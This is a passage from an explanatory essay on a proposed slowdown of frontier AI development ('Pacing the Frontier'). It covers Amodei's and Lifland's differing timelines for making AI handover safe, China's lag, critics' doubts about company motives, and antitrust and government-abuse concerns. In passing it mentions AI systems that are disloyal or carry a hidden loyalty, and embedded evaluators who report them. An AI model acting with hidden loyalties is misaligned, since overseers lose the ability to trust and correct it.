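Lifland welcomes the waiting period and the evaluators but thinks Amodei is far too optimistic. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks making the danger very small would take many years, even with AI helping the safety researchers.

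Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about k. If the danger at handover fell from 30% to 3% in two years, k would be about 1.15, and with h at 1% the best date for handover would be about three years away. If the same reduction took fifteen years, k would be about 0.15 and the best date would be about ten years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Publishing how quickly known alignment faults become rarer from one model to the next would give outsiders evidence they could check.

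How long the United States can wait also depends on China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore have less to follow. The article concludes that a slowdown would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. A delay of five months might be possible without an agreement with China, but one of many years would not. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", which makes an agreement look difficult. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, however.

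Other critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that a slowdown suits companies for which each new model costs more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, but he too has a financial interest, because his company sells the chips. A measure can still reduce the danger if the people who propose it profit from it, though their interest is a good reason to let someone else write the details.

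A government would probably be the one to impose a slowdown, because competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking the law against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. But a government that can stop a company from training a model can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let it slow down every company except a favourite, which would then have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Lifland accepts that there are "many huge problems" with giving a government this power, but thinks it's better than trusting companies to weigh the benefits and dangers of their own work. Embedded evaluators carry less of this risk, since they can report a system that is disloyal or has a hidden loyalty, but can't command it.

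In the United States, Congress has passed little AI legislation, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders want an AI bill. The White House may still oppose it. Until a law passes, the companies can shorten or abandon their waiting periods at any time.
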